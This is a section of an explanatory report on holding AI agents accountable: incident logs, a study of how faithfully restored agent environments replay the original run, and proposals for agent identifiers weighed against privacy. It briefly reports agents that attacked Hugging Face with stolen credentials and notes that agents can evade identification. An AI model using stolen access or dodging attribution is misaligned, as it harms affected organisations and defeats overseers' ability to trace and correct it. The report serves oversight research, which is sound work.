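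| Messages, and the posts each agent read | Which agents could have influenced which others |
| Model version and harness settings | Whether the agents had a common cause, and how to run the same agents again |
| Operator's identity | Which accounts had the same owner, and whom to question |

Without such records, researchers studying Moltbook had to infer human involvement from signs such as the timing of posts. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) also counts the traces that agents leave in a shared environment as evidence about a group. People can easily destroy these traces while fixing a problem, as happened when OpenAI's repair of the repository erased the earlier message board.

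A saved copy of an agent's environment may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored each save five times. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Different tool calls failed in the restored copies because the saved files did not include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved this position too, every copy matched the original.

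No language model took part in this test, and the final scores never differed, so the error might not have changed an investigator's conclusion. But the test does show that agreement between copies is not enough, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history to report how closely the restored agent matched the original run. If exact repetition is impossible, as it may be for models on a company's servers, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept repeated runs that match the original behaviour within a margin fixed in advance.

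### Agent identifiers and privacy

Even a complete log is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it describes. An agent identifier would be a code that an agent presents when it posts, trades or logs in, linking the action to a specific instance, model version and operator. Such codes could have shown which Moltbook accounts belonged to the same person. Incident reports could also list the identifiers involved, so that two organisations could tell if they had encountered the same agents.

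An identifier would lead to a responsible person or company, unlike the signatures that agents used on OpenAI's message board. But it would do little against agents that avoid using one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and would have been unlikely to present an identifier that led back to OpenAI.

The main objection is privacy. An agent's memory may contain its owner's emails, purchases and health problems, and a register of everything a person's agents do would be a detailed record of that person's life. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* acknowledges that anyone who applied its method to data with names attached could single out individual users.

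The paper deals with this by publishing results only for sets of more than 16,000 users. That protects individuals and is enough for research on how groups behave, but it would not help an investigator who has to find one operator. For that purpose, the identifier could work like a car's number plate. Other agents and websites would see only a code, and a separate body would reveal the name behind it after a serious incident. Operators could keep the full logs and deposit a digital fingerprint of each one, which would reveal any later change to the log.

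These safeguards reduce how much information others hold, but they require trust in whoever keeps the register, which a government or company could misuse. They are also easier to impose on a large provider than on private users, who can run OpenClaw on their own computers with an openly available model. A website could turn away agents without an identifier, but only if it could tell them apart from people.
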